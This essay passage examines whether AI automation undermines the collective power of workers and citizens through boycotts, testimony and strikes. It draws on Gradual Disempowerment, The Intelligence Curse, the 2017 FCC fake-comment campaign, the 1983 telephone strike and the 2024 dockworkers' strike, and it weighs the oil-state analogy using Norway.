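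Boycotts take effort because each customer has to remember which companies to avoid and check the labels. A customer's own AI agent could do this after a single instruction, but an agent that belongs to the shop may not carry it out. A boycott also requires a company that sells to the public and customers with money to spend. Hadfield and Koh describe a theoretical model by Ely and Szentes in which machines that are too good at copying themselves take over production, and human consumption falls to zero. That is an extreme case, but people who lose their wages also lose much of their power as customers.

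The American Legion's 1,500 cases of neglected veterans were persuasive because real men had waited for help. An agent could write up 1,500 cases overnight, but somebody must have lived through them and be willing to answer questions under oath. Courts likewise require a plaintiff who has suffered harm.

Testimony loses its value if officials can't tell whether it comes from real people. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission in 2017 about its rules for internet providers were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them, and one college student had used ordinary software to generate 7.7 million for the other side. Current AI can also make each comment different. Associations have good reason to keep verified membership lists and branches where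 people have met one another, because these could help show that their comments came from real people.

This means leaders will need members whenever they want a crowd, a witness or a strike. It does not force them to consult members, and cheap staff work can make members easier to ignore.

### Does automation end the strike?

The strike is the members' strongest weapon in many of the cases above, and it works because an employer can't operate without its workers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments have served human interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI takes over that work, the people in charge will lose a reason to keep the rest content. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares the result to countries that live on oil. A government funded by oil has less need of educated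 and healthy taxpayers, and a government or company that gets its output from AI might neglect people in the same way.

Automation has weakened strikes before. In August 1983, about 675,000 American telephone workers went on strike for about three weeks. Automatic switches connected most calls, managers handled some of the rest, and many customers barely noticed.

About 45,000 dockworkers stopped container traffic at ports from Maine to Texas in October 2024, although machines had already replaced most of the people who once loaded ships by hand. Unlike the telephone system, which could run for weeks without most of its staff, the ports couldn't run for a day without the dockworkers. After three days the employers agreed to raise pay by about 62 percent over six years, and the following January the union also won limits on further automation.

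The damage a strike does depends on how much work stops, which may have little to do with how many workers leave. If a port earns $10 million a day with 1,000 workers, a strike that closes it costs $10,000 a day per striker. If automation leaves 100 workers and the port still can't open without them, the figure rises to $100,000. But if the port can run at 90 percent without them, the strike costs only $1 million a day in total, and the employer can hold out longer.

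This is a strong reply to the claim that partial automation must weaken workers. It suggests that the few who remain at a bottleneck may become more powerful for a time, and Olson's theory predicts that such a small group would organize easily. But the more each remaining worker can cost the employer, the more the employer gains by replacing her too. And 100 well-paid crane operators have little reason to strike for a rent law that would benefit a million strangers. They could win a great deal for themselves while everyone else lost the power to halt work.

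Physical jobs may hold out longer than office work, and customers may insist on people in some roles. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention judges, pilots and therapists. Laws that require a human in charge, such as professional licensing, also preserve some power to strike. These protections help workers in the occupations they cover, and opponents can repeal the laws.

The oil comparison is less secure than Drago and Laine's argument requires. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that countries did not generally become more authoritarian as they came to depend more on oil and minerals. Others, including Michael Ross, reply that oil has hindered democracy since the 1970s, when governments took control of the industry. Norway already had a long-established democracy and strong unions when it found oil in 1969, and it put much of the revenue into a public fund.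 Its government still depends on voters, although it depends less on their taxes.

If Norway is a guide, workers would do best to use their strike power to win legal rights, such as seats on company boards or a share of profits, while they still have that power. The dockworkers' limits on automation are a small step in that direction, but the contract that sets them expires in 2030.
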